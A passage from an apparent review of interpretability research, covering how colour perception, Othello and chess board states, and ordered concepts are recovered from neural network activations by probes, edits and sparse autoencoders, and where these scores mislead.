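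Loyola and colleagues' formula doesn't correct for this, and the scores for their samples of 122 descriptions peaked at 0.20 to 0.26. Those scores mean little until someone shuffles the model's own activations and scores them for comparison. The larger samples are less affected. With 2,916 descriptions, the useless model would score about 0.05, so the peaks of 0.31 to 0.40 for basic colour terms are real. The peaks of 0.07 to 0.10 for the other descriptions might not be, because the useless model would score about 0.06 there.

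The same inflation may exaggerate the fall in alignment towards the output. The inflation is larger in layers whose activations spread over more dimensions, and Loyola and colleagues found the highest alignment in those layers. They attribute the disappearance of colour structure in later layers to activations narrowing to fewer dimensions, but this narrowing would lower the scores even if no layer had any colour structure.

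Their comparison between languages is even more vulnerable to this problem, because two useless models of the kind just described would score exactly 1 against each other. They applied the same measure to descriptions of the same colours in two languages and found average scores of 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the final layer. From this they conclude that models share a colour geometry across languages, although it is only weakly perceptual.

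*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calibrates each score against scores from shuffled versions of the same data. The results closely match those from the standard mathematical correction, and the method also works for measures that have no such correction.

### Changing the reference

Even a perfect measure would only show agreement with CIELAB, which is one of several descriptions of human colour vision.

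| Reference | What people did | What it records | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIELAB | Matched and compared colours | Distances between colours | Doubtful for large differences |
| Munsell chips with names | Named the chips | One category for each chip | Ignores differences within a category |
| Similarity judgments | Rated pairs of colours | Perceived similarity | Covers few colours |
| Fuzzy categories | Answered a colour-naming survey | Partial membership in many categories | Depends on a formula fitted to the answers |

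In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) tested CIELAB itself against ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, who judged how different pairs of colours look, from a set of 93. CIELAB distances, calculated with the 2000 colour-difference formula, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these ratings. GPT-4 was given the colours as web colour codes and rated every pair, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ones.

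That looks like a small difference, but a stricter test separated the two completely. It hides the names of the colours and tries to match them from the distances alone, much as someone might identify the towns on an unlabelled map from a table of distances. If D and D′ are the two distance tables, the method looks for the matching Γ that minimizes

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where Γ_ik is the weight on colour *i* in one table being colour *k* in the other. GPT-4's ratings put 91.4% of the colours in the right place. CIELAB managed 4.3%, or four colours out of 93, when chance is about one. These are GPT-4's answers, so they reveal nothing directly about its activations. But if CIELAB were a model and human judgments were the reference, a researcher using this test would conclude that CIELAB doesn't capture human colour similarity.

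Results also depend on which colours are tested. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked five models that take both images and text to name Munsell chips. They agreed with people on 94% to 98% of 111 typical, strongly coloured chips. On the full set of 330, their accuracy was 70% to 83% when judged against computational models of colour naming. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that models of this type represent 100 hues in a ring, with the hues English speakers call green bunched together. This bunching is an error under a measure based on even spacing, but it might improve the score under one based on colour names.

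Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared references directly, using eleven networks that turn images into activations. They showed each network the 330 chips, both as flat patches and as shaded spheres. Their reference was COLIBRI, a model that Shamoi helped to develop from a survey of 2,496 people. It has 86 overlapping categories, so a colour can be mostly red and partly dark red. Igali and Shamoi asked three things: whether the activations form clusters that match each chip's main category, whether their distances follow the graded memberships, and whether they still do so after controlling for CIELAB. For the last, they used the partial correlation

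p = (ρ_mf − ρ_ml ρ_fl) / √((1 − ρ_ml²)(1 − ρ_fl²))

where ρ_mf is the correlation between the model and the fuzzy categories, ρ_ml is between the model and CIELAB, and ρ_fl is between the two references. These are the results for four of the networks on shaded spheres. Zero means chance agreement in the first column and no correlation in the others.

| Network | Training | Match with main categories | Match with graded categories | Graded, controlling for CIELAB |
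|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Fill in hidden parts of images | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| CLIP-B | Match images with captions | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SigLIP-2-L | Match images with captions | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP-L | Match images with captions | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

With one category per chip, the networks are practically tied, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. With graded categories, the two MAE networks are clearly ahead. Igali and Shamoi also discuss an earlier comparison of sixteen networks with human similarity judgments, in which CLIP came closest to people. The two studies have different top performers, but they don't contradict each other because they tested different sets of networks.

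MAE's lead may also come from its training on pixels rather than from more human-like colour vision. MAE learns to reconstruct pixels, and COLIBRI computes its memberships from a pixel's red, green and blue values. Controlling for CIELAB doesn't remove what they share through those values. Scoring the raw pixel values as another baseline would help settle this.

### What a low score means

A low score against CIELAB may mean that the measure missed the structure, that the model lacks it, or that CIELAB was the wrong reference. Results from Loyola and colleagues give some support to the first explanation, because a probe could separate warm from cool colours almost perfectly in models whose kernel alignment never rose much above 0.2. This distinction is coarse, and a single word often reveals it, so the result doesn't prove that the models have a full colour space. But kernel alignment could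 miss such a space because, like other comparisons of distances, it depends on everything in the activations, and colour may be a small part of that.

A poor choice of reference is less likely to be the main cause. CIELAB is an imperfect guide to human judgments, but it correlates with them at 0.71, so a model with human-like colour similarities should also match CIELAB more than slightly.

A fourth possibility is that the text doesn't say what the colour is. The inventive names include the French for "girlfriend" and "brass quartet". Nobody could place those on a colour chart, so a low score on them is not evidence against a model. Researchers can find out what score is achievable by giving people the same names without the colours, asking them to choose a chip for each, and scoring their choices against CIELAB. The measure also needs a harder check, in which CIELAB's three coordinates are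 only a small part of a realistic set of activations. Both checks are practical for colour because researchers can ask people what they see, which they can't do for a concept such as deception in a model.

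## Board positions in Othello models

A board game provides an exact reference, unlike CIELAB, which only approximates how people see colour. The rules determine what is on every square after every move, so a researcher can replay a game and check a model's activations square by square. Most research of this kind uses Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs flip to that colour. A player with no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

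The standard model, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It takes a list of moves, such as C5, E6, and predicts the next one. Its vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square outside the centre four. Its training data doesn't state that the game has a board, that C5 is next to C6, or that the discs have colours.

### Reading and editing the board

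For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The random-game version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorizing games can't explain this. When the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and retrained the model, it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games that included that opening.

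They then trained two kinds of probe, linear probes and small two-layer neural networks, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind reached at any of the model's eight layers. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
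| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The non-linear probe found the board almost perfectly in the trained networks, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probe may have computed the board itself. The untrained network provides some evidence against this, because its activations still carry some information about the players' moves and the non-linear probe couldn't work out the board from that. But the probe could still have completed a calculation that a trained network had only started.

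To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations by gradient steps until the probe classified the disc on a chosen square, such as E6, as black instead of white. They repeated the edit at each of the last five layers because later layers otherwise partly restored the original disc. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so the rules determine exactly how the output should change. Chen and colleagues later made similar edits to city locations in GPT-Neo.

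For an edited board with ten legal moves, for example, the researchers took the model's top ten predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal ones missing. Over 1,000 test cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have memorized which moves follow them. Errors on these boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These results are much better evidence than the attempt to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires.

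### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model and changed only the probe's labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, higher than the 98.7% of a non-linear probe with the original labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found nearly the same difference in a model they trained themselves, with 75.8% accuracy for the original labels and 99.5% for the new ones.

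The square D5 shows why the labels matter. It starts with a white disc, and black moves first. In one game, black plays C5 and flips D5 to black. White then plays E6, which flips a different disc. In another game, black plays F4, white plays F5, and D5 stays white. Suppose the model has one direction for the owner of D5, with value *m* = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another for whose turn it is, with value *t* = 1 for black and −1 for white.

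| Moves so far | Disc on D5 | Next to move | Owner | *m* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | Black | White | Yours | −1 | −1 |
| C5, E6 | Black | Black | Mine | 1 | 1 |
| F4 | White | White | Mine | 1 | −1 |
| F4, F5 | White | Black | Yours | −1 | 1 |

In the first game D5 doesn't change between the two moves, but *m* changes sign because the turn passes to the other player. A linear probe for "black" needs a weighted sum *am* + *bt* + *c* that is higher in the first two rows than in the last two. The sums are −*a* − *b* + *c* and *a* + *b* + *c* in the first two rows, and *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c* in the last two. Both pairs average *c*, so no choice of weights can put both black rows above both white ones. The colour is the product *m* × *t*, which a non-linear probe can learn.

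This also explains why the linear probe was wrong only about a quarter of the time. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, so a linear probe can read that. About 47% of squares are occupied, and guessing their colour would give an overall error of about 23%, close to the probes' measured error.

The new labels make sense for the model's task, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the mover, whatever their colour. Evidence that doesn't come from probes also supports them. Two studies, one by Nanda and colleagues and one by Hazineh and colleagues, found parts of the network, called attention heads, that gather information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that do so only from the opponent's.

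Directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" made it much simpler to edit the model's internal board. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for the new state to the activations at every layer, with no gradient steps. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. Because such a simple edit worked, it is unlikely that the board structure came from the original non-linear probe rather than the model.

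A sound method failed here because the researchers described the known structure in terms that the model doesn't use. Black and white are correct labels, and a program can convert them to mine and yours without losing information, but a linear probe could find the board only with mine and yours. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A researcher who had tried only linear probes with the original labels would have seen 20.4% error, compared with 26.7% for an untrained network, and could reasonably have concluded that the model hardly tracks the board. Researchers could notice the failure because the model almost always made legal moves, and they could fix it because they knew what was on the board.

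"Mine" and "yours" may not be the final description of how Othello models represent the board either. A linear probe uses a separate direction for each of three states on 64 squares, 192 in total, so "D5 is mine" and "D6 is mine" have unrelated directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaces these with one vector **r** for each square and one vector **f** for each state. Its probe turns the activations into a matrix **B** and scores each pairing of square and state as **r**ᵀ**Bf**. It reaches 99% accuracy with 58% of the linear probe's parameters.

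The vectors for the squares partly reproduce the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounts for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. Some of that comes from the game itself, since nearby discs tend to flip together. To measure this, Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on artificial activations. They made each activation by adding up random vectors, one for the state of each square in a real Othello position. Distance on the board then accounted for 24% of the variation, so the statistics of the game explain almost half of the original result. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and owners separately.

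### Other models and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When predicting two moves in a row, these models made errors 2.8% to 6.2% of the time, while models trained on championship games made errors at least 21.9% of the time. Models pretrained on ordinary language usually did no better than models trained from scratch, and often did worse.

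Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether different models represent the game in the same way. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, without using information about which game positions corresponded. After mapping, the cosine similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.73 to 0.97. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the probe results.

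High similarity between Othello models probably isn't evidence that they represent the board accurately, because the study compared the models with each other and never with the true board. Two models could match because both represent the list of moves in a similar way. These models had also trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, their top predictions on random games were illegal 27% to 38% of the time, so high similarity evidently doesn't require an accurate board. The study does show that learning to play legally isn't limited to one small network.

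Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, give better evidence that the board representation is general, because they changed the rules of the game. In one variant, only the outermost trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player can move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. They trained each model on a mix of ordinary Othello and one of these variants, then fitted a separate probe for each game. Directions from the ordinary game's probe worked almost as well for editing the model's board representation in the variant as directions from the variant's own probe. This sharing would not be expected if the model had learned only a separate set of associations between moves for each game.

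They also made a version of Othello with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. In a model trained on both versions, the two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. After the best possible rotation, the similarity was 0.98. Random directions reach 0.68 after the same procedure, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to line up 192 vectors. The relevant comparison is therefore between 0.98 and 0.68, and the result is still well above that baseline.

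### Neurons that follow local rules

Othello-GPT can't work out the board by starting with the four centre discs and applying each move in turn, because that would take a processing step for every move, and a game can have 60 moves while the model has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues found that the model also has directions for which discs the latest move flipped, and that it uses them. Subtracting such a direction reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board with that disc unflipped. To work out the current board from these flips, however, the model would still need to know the board before the latest move.

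The alternative is to apply many rules at once, each covering a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier research that follows one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" for the next player. This is right if the move trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. But the rule doesn't check who owns any of these discs, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

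Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the state of every square, the latest move and the latest flips. Each path through a tree had at most four questions. In layer 5 of the model, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a move legal, such as a diagonal with an empty square, then one of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own.

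They also replaced the well-predicted neurons with the output of their trees, and the model still made mostly legal predictions. Removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

In a more specific test, they took a square such as H3 and switched off the neurons that, according to their rules, detect one diagonal leading to it. If the rules are right, this should lower the probability the model gives H3 when that diagonal makes the move legal, but not when a different line does. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the cases with the matching diagonal and 8% of the cases with a different line. So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe. But in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the model must also detect when it is legal.

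### Detecting illegal moves

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether the activations reveal that a move has broken the rules. They generated 1,000 games by sampling from Othello-GPT's predictions, and 115 contained at least one illegal move. This is more than its error rate of 0.01% would suggest, because that rate counts only the model's top prediction, while sampling occasionally picks an unlikely one.

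To study violations in a controlled way, the researchers replaced one move in legal games with an illegal move of a known kind: a move to an occupied square, a move that traps no opposing discs, or a move that would be legal only for the opponent. A linear probe on the activations at the replaced move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also had to identify the kind of violation, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

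The probe was worst at detecting moves to occupied squares. This is surprising because checking whether a square is occupied is simpler than checking for trapped discs, and a separate board probe at the same layer classified 99% of squares correctly. A probe may therefore be poor at detecting moves that plainly contradict the board position, even when another probe can recover that position.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't need any examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next,

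d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

where z_t is the list of activations at move *t*. They compared each distance with the usual distance at the same point in legal games, and found that steps tend to be shorter than usual after an illegal move. The detector's score is high when the steps from the suspect move onwards are shorter, relative to normal, than the steps before it.

A randomly chosen illegal move got a higher score than a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The rate was 76% for moves that trap nothing and 60% for moves to occupied squares. Measuring distances between sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations raised the overall rate from 68% to about 75%, although that was the best result from eight types of autoencoder. With the most balanced threshold on the raw activations, the detector would catch about 66% of violations and wrongly flag about 32% of legal moves.

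The detector may be responding to unexpected moves rather than illegal ones. The model learned from random legal games, in which every legal move is about equally likely, so an illegal move is always unexpected too. Repeating the experiment on the championship version could separate the two explanations, because a terrible but legal move would also be unexpected there. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the activation changes they measured affect the model's later moves.

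### A board, a set of rules, or both

The evidence for a board is compatible with the evidence for local rules. Most of the rules that Singh and colleagues found refer to whether particular squares are empty, mine or yours, so they depend on a representation of the board. The early layers seem to build that representation from many local rules like the A4 example, and the later layers use more local rules to find legal moves. None of these studies found a single rule for trapping discs that works anywhere on the board, like the one a person or a short program would use.

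The model doesn't always compute the full board before the legal moves either. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the correct set of moves could be read out. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves often came first. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so cruder rules may be enough to predict them. But the model still uses the board then, since editing its board representation late in the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

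Accurate decoding can't show whether a model computes the board with one general rule or many local ones, because a probe would score the same either way. Accuracy is also lower for whole boards than for single squares. If a probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right only 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴). In practice, errors are more common near the end of a game, so the share of fully correct boards is probably higher than 77% early on and lower later.

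Decoding the board from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Hazineh and colleagues trained a model with a single layer and one attention head, which still predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read about 91% of squares from single-layer models, but editing their representation of the board had little effect on their predictions. Some of that 91% may just reflect who played on each square, and a baseline that ignores flips would show how much. In their eight-layer model, the probes were most accurate in the last few layers, but editing either of the last two had no effect, presumably because the model had already used the board.

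Legal moves are also weak evidence that a model represents the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an invented game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A model that always gives every column a probability of one in seven uses no information about the board, but its next move is valid in more than 99% of positions. The paper proposes a stricter test of whether a model allows the same continuations after two different lists of moves that lead to the same board. According to Cao and colleagues, Othello-GPT fails this test when trained on championship games but does much better when trained on random ones. The championship version already had a higher probe error, at least 9.4%, so its failure isn't clear evidence that a model can fail the test when its board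 is perfectly readable.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what Othello models rely on when they learn a new task. They randomly labeled each board 0 or 1, trained the models further on a few examples, and looked at their answers on other boards. A model that generalized by board would give the same answer whenever two games reached the same board, and unrelated answers for different boards. The models tended to give the same answer for different boards that had the same legal moves.

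This fits the other results. Othello-GPT is trained to list legal moves, and it computes the board as a step towards that list. Its last layers may represent little besides the legal moves that is useful for a new task, even though a probe can still read almost every square from them.

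## Scoring sparse autoencoders on games and ordered concepts

Researchers can also use board games to rank interpretability methods, and have done so mostly for sparse autoencoders, which come in many versions. The usual scores measure how closely an autoencoder reconstructs the activations, how few features it uses for each one, and how well the network still predicts when the reconstruction replaces the original. These scores don't measure whether the features match anything real.

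In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) scored autoencoder features against the state of the game board. They trained over 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and over 500 more on a network of the same design that had learned chess from 16 million human games.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

A board state property is a yes-or-no fact about a position, such as "there is a knight on f3". Othello has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 of them, one for each square and owner. Chess has 8 × 8 × 12 = 768, one for each square and type of piece. The researchers also added tactical properties for chess, such as forks and pins.

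The researchers first turned each feature into a yes-or-no signal. It counts as "on" when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest strength it reaches. They then compared it with a property using the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the feature is on) and recall (how often the feature is on when the property holds):

F1 = 2 × (positions with both) / (positions with the feature on + positions with the property)

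Coverage is the highest F1 that any single feature reaches for each property, averaged over the properties. Here is an invented example with 1,000 positions and three properties.

| Property | Property holds | Best feature is on | Both | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight on f3 | 200 | 180 | 160 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Pawn on e4 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
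| King in check | 50 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Coverage is (0.84 + 0.40 + 0.90)/3, or 0.71.

The second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the features together recover the board. Using 1,000 games, the researchers labelled each feature with every property it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they counted a property as present whenever any feature with that label was on, and computed the F1 score for the whole board.

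The two scores can differ widely. Suppose three more features detect the pawn on e4, each in a different 100 of the remaining 300 positions. Reconstruction would then find the pawn every time, while coverage would stay at 0.40 for that property. Reconstruction would also exclude the knight and check features in the table, because their precision is below 0.95.

These are the best scores Karvonen and colleagues obtained for the pieces on the board:

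| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random weights in the network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recovered most of the board without labels, but usually from features that each cover only some of the relevant positions. Many chess features respond to combinations, such as a pawn on e4 together with a knight on f3.

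Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features scored equally well on the usual measures, but the larger ones did better on the suite's measures of coverage and reconstruction. Part of the gain in coverage could come from picking the best features out of twice as many. Reconstruction is less prone to this problem because it tests the labels on new games.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the suite to test a new training method, p-annealing. Most autoencoders keep the number of active features low by penalizing the sum of their strengths, which also makes the strengths too small. P-annealing penalizes the sum of the strengths raised to a power *p*, and lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training, so the penalty comes closer to a count of active features. The resulting autoencoders did about as well as gated autoencoders, which need 50% more computation.

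### What the scores give away for free

Pieces that haven't moved can inflate an autoencoder's board reconstruction score. The chess network's first layer contains very little information about the board, but an autoencoder trained on it scored 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted. Most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so knowing how many moves have been played is enough to guess where they are. When Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01.

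Coverage has a similar problem with common properties. If a property holds in a fraction *p* of positions, a feature that is always on has precision *p* and recall 1, so its F1 score is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For a property that holds 35% of the time, that is already 0.52. The chess results for individual properties show why this matters:

| Property for the player to move | Linear probe | Coverage, trained network | Coverage, random weights |
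|---|---|---|---|
| King is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has moves with ambiguous notation | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The score of 0.96 for the queen is only slightly higher than the 0.93 from random weights. En passant, a special capture that is legal only immediately after certain pawn moves, is much better evidence that the features reflect something the network learned. The perfect score for check may overstate what the network learned, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign and the trained network could just carry that sign forward.

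Cao and colleagues found another complication with the Othello scores when they reused the suite to choose autoencoders for detecting illegal moves. The code lists three possible states for each of the 64 squares, "mine", "yours" and "blank", which makes 192 properties. It leaves the blank ones out of the scoring but still divides by 192, so a perfect dictionary would score 128/192, or 0.667.

Cao and colleagues kept this denominator so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. If the published Othello coverage of 0.52 uses the same denominator, the corrected value is 0.78. The linear probes' score of 0.99 can't have used it, so the table above would overstate their lead. The correction also raises the score for random weights from 0.27 to about 0.41. Features that are always on would get nearly all of that score, about 0.40, because each player owns roughly a quarter of the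 squares on average.

The error lowers every autoencoder's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It matters when someone takes a score of 0.52 to mean that an autoencoder finds about half the board.

### General features with gaps

A feature can also miss cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead, which is called feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. Absorption lets the autoencoder use one feature instead of two, but it leaves a gap in the general feature. On a board,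 such gaps would lower coverage but might hardly change reconstruction, because the specific features fill them.

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, discourages this by making smaller dictionaries work without the larger ones. In the version for Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimizes the sum of the errors,

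L = Σₘ ‖**x** − **x̂**ₘ‖²

where **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. A general feature can't leave "Lily" to a later one, because the smallest dictionary has to handle the name too.

The researchers also measured absorption using English spelling as the known structure. They looked for features that respond to words starting with a given letter, then checked how often these features failed to respond and a more specific feature responded instead. With an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka autoencoder and 0.49 for a standard one with the same rule for choosing active features. The Matryoshka version reconstructed slightly less of the variation in the activations, 70% against 72%, so choosing by reconstruction alone would have favored the autoencoder with more absorption.

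### Autoencoders on untrained language models

Random weights gave much lower board scores, but the scores commonly used for language models are often similar for trained and random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several randomized versions, including the models as they were before training.

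One of their scores measures how well a language model can explain the features. The model reads passages in which a feature is strong and writes a description of the feature. It then receives other passages with words marked and decides which marks fit the description. For the largest Pythia model, these scores overlapped between trained and random weights. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. As a stricter null model, the researchers replaced each word's vector with new random numbers every time the word appeared, and the explanation scores fell close to chance.

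The explanations for the random networks may still be correct. Many of the features respond to a single word, such as "papers" or "trainers", and "responds to the word papers" is an accurate description. A random network scrambles its input but still produces similar activations whenever the same word appears, so an autoencoder can find features for individual words even if the network has learned nothing.

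To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained networks, as they would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random networks. A wide spread isn't enough by itself, because the version with fresh random numbers also had one, and the explaining model could describe hardly any of its features.

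Heap and colleagues suggest that the board-game results differ because the data differ. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and tied to particular words in the input, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork may be common and has no word of its own. The scoring probably matters too, because any property that fits a feature counts in the explanation test, even a word in the input, while the board suite checks for specific properties that mostly don't appear in the move list. The board suite's scores for random weights are high mainly where a property is common or easy to guess from the moves.

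### A shape spread over many features

Board properties are separate facts, so a dictionary of separate features suits them. Weekdays, ages and temperatures are ordered along a ring or a curve, which a single feature can't represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means for an autoencoder to recover such a shape.

Suppose a manifold lies in a space of *k* dimensions, which is two for a circle. An autoencoder captures it at precision ε if one fixed group *S* of at most *k* features is enough to reconstruct every point **x** on it:

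‖**x** − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and zᵢ(**x**) is its strength. The same group of features has to work for the whole shape, so an autoencoder can't use one pair for Monday and another for Thursday.

This definition is slightly too strict for a circle. Feature strengths can't be negative, so two features can only produce points in the wedge between their directions. An autoencoder therefore needs at least three features to cover the whole circle, unless a constant offset moves the circle into that wedge. The researchers allow for this by also testing groups with one or two extra features.

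The alternative is tiling, in which different features cover different parts of the shape. Tiling has two forms. In shattering, each feature covers its own part and few are active together, as with one feature for each weekday. In dilution, many overlapping features cover every part. On a Monday, for instance, features for Monday, the start of the week and working days might all be active. The reconstruction can be accurate in all these cases, so the usual scores can't be used to tell which one has occurred.

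Bhalla and colleagues prove that accurate reconstruction implies capture if the dictionary already contains *k* features that span the right space and the cosine similarity between any two features in the dictionary is below 1/(2*k* − 1). For a circle, *k* is 2, so the limit is 1/3. Seven features spaced evenly around the circle, one per weekday, would exceed it, because neighbouring features have a similarity of cos(360°/7), or about 0.62. The proof also assumes an ideal method for choosing which features to use, so it doesn't show that ordinary training leads to capture.

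They tested this first on artificial data, where they knew every shape. They built 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, and placed them in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds. They trained autoencoders with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. For each manifold, they selected a few features whose directions best matched it and measured how much of its contribution those features could reconstruct.

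Capture was best when about four features could be active. With too few, unrelated manifolds shared features, and with many, redundant features covered each part of a manifold. But four active features allow only one for each of the four manifolds, and most of the manifolds need two or three dimensions, so even the best of these autoencoders probably didn't fully capture them.

The researchers then collected activations from Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that varied one concept at a time: ages (such as "They are 34 years old"), temperatures, weekdays, years, and colours given by their web codes. They trained five types of autoencoder on general text and analysed those that explained about 85% or more of the variation in the activations.

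None of the autoencoder types captured the concepts compactly. A group's reconstruction of a concept kept improving as the researchers added features, even when the group had many more features than the shape has dimensions. Individual features were active over only parts of a concept, and it took a larger group to trace the whole curve. The researchers conclude that current autoencoders dilute these shapes across many features.

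The autoencoders preserved the geometry. Feature directions matched poorly across autoencoders, but the researchers found close agreement when they compared how the features responded to the values of one concept. A researcher who looks at one feature at a time could therefore miss a shape that is present in the dictionary.

Scattering a concept across several features isn't always an error. Most autoencoders represented years with some features that activated on every tenth year and others that indicated the decade. Feucht and colleagues found that the same language model calculates with separate circles for different parts of a number, so this split may reflect the model's own structure rather than fragment a single curve of years. Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays behave more like seven separate states than points on a continuous ring, and one feature per day would describe that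 well. We can't determine from the calendar whether a good dictionary should contain one ring or seven features.

### Finding the features that belong together

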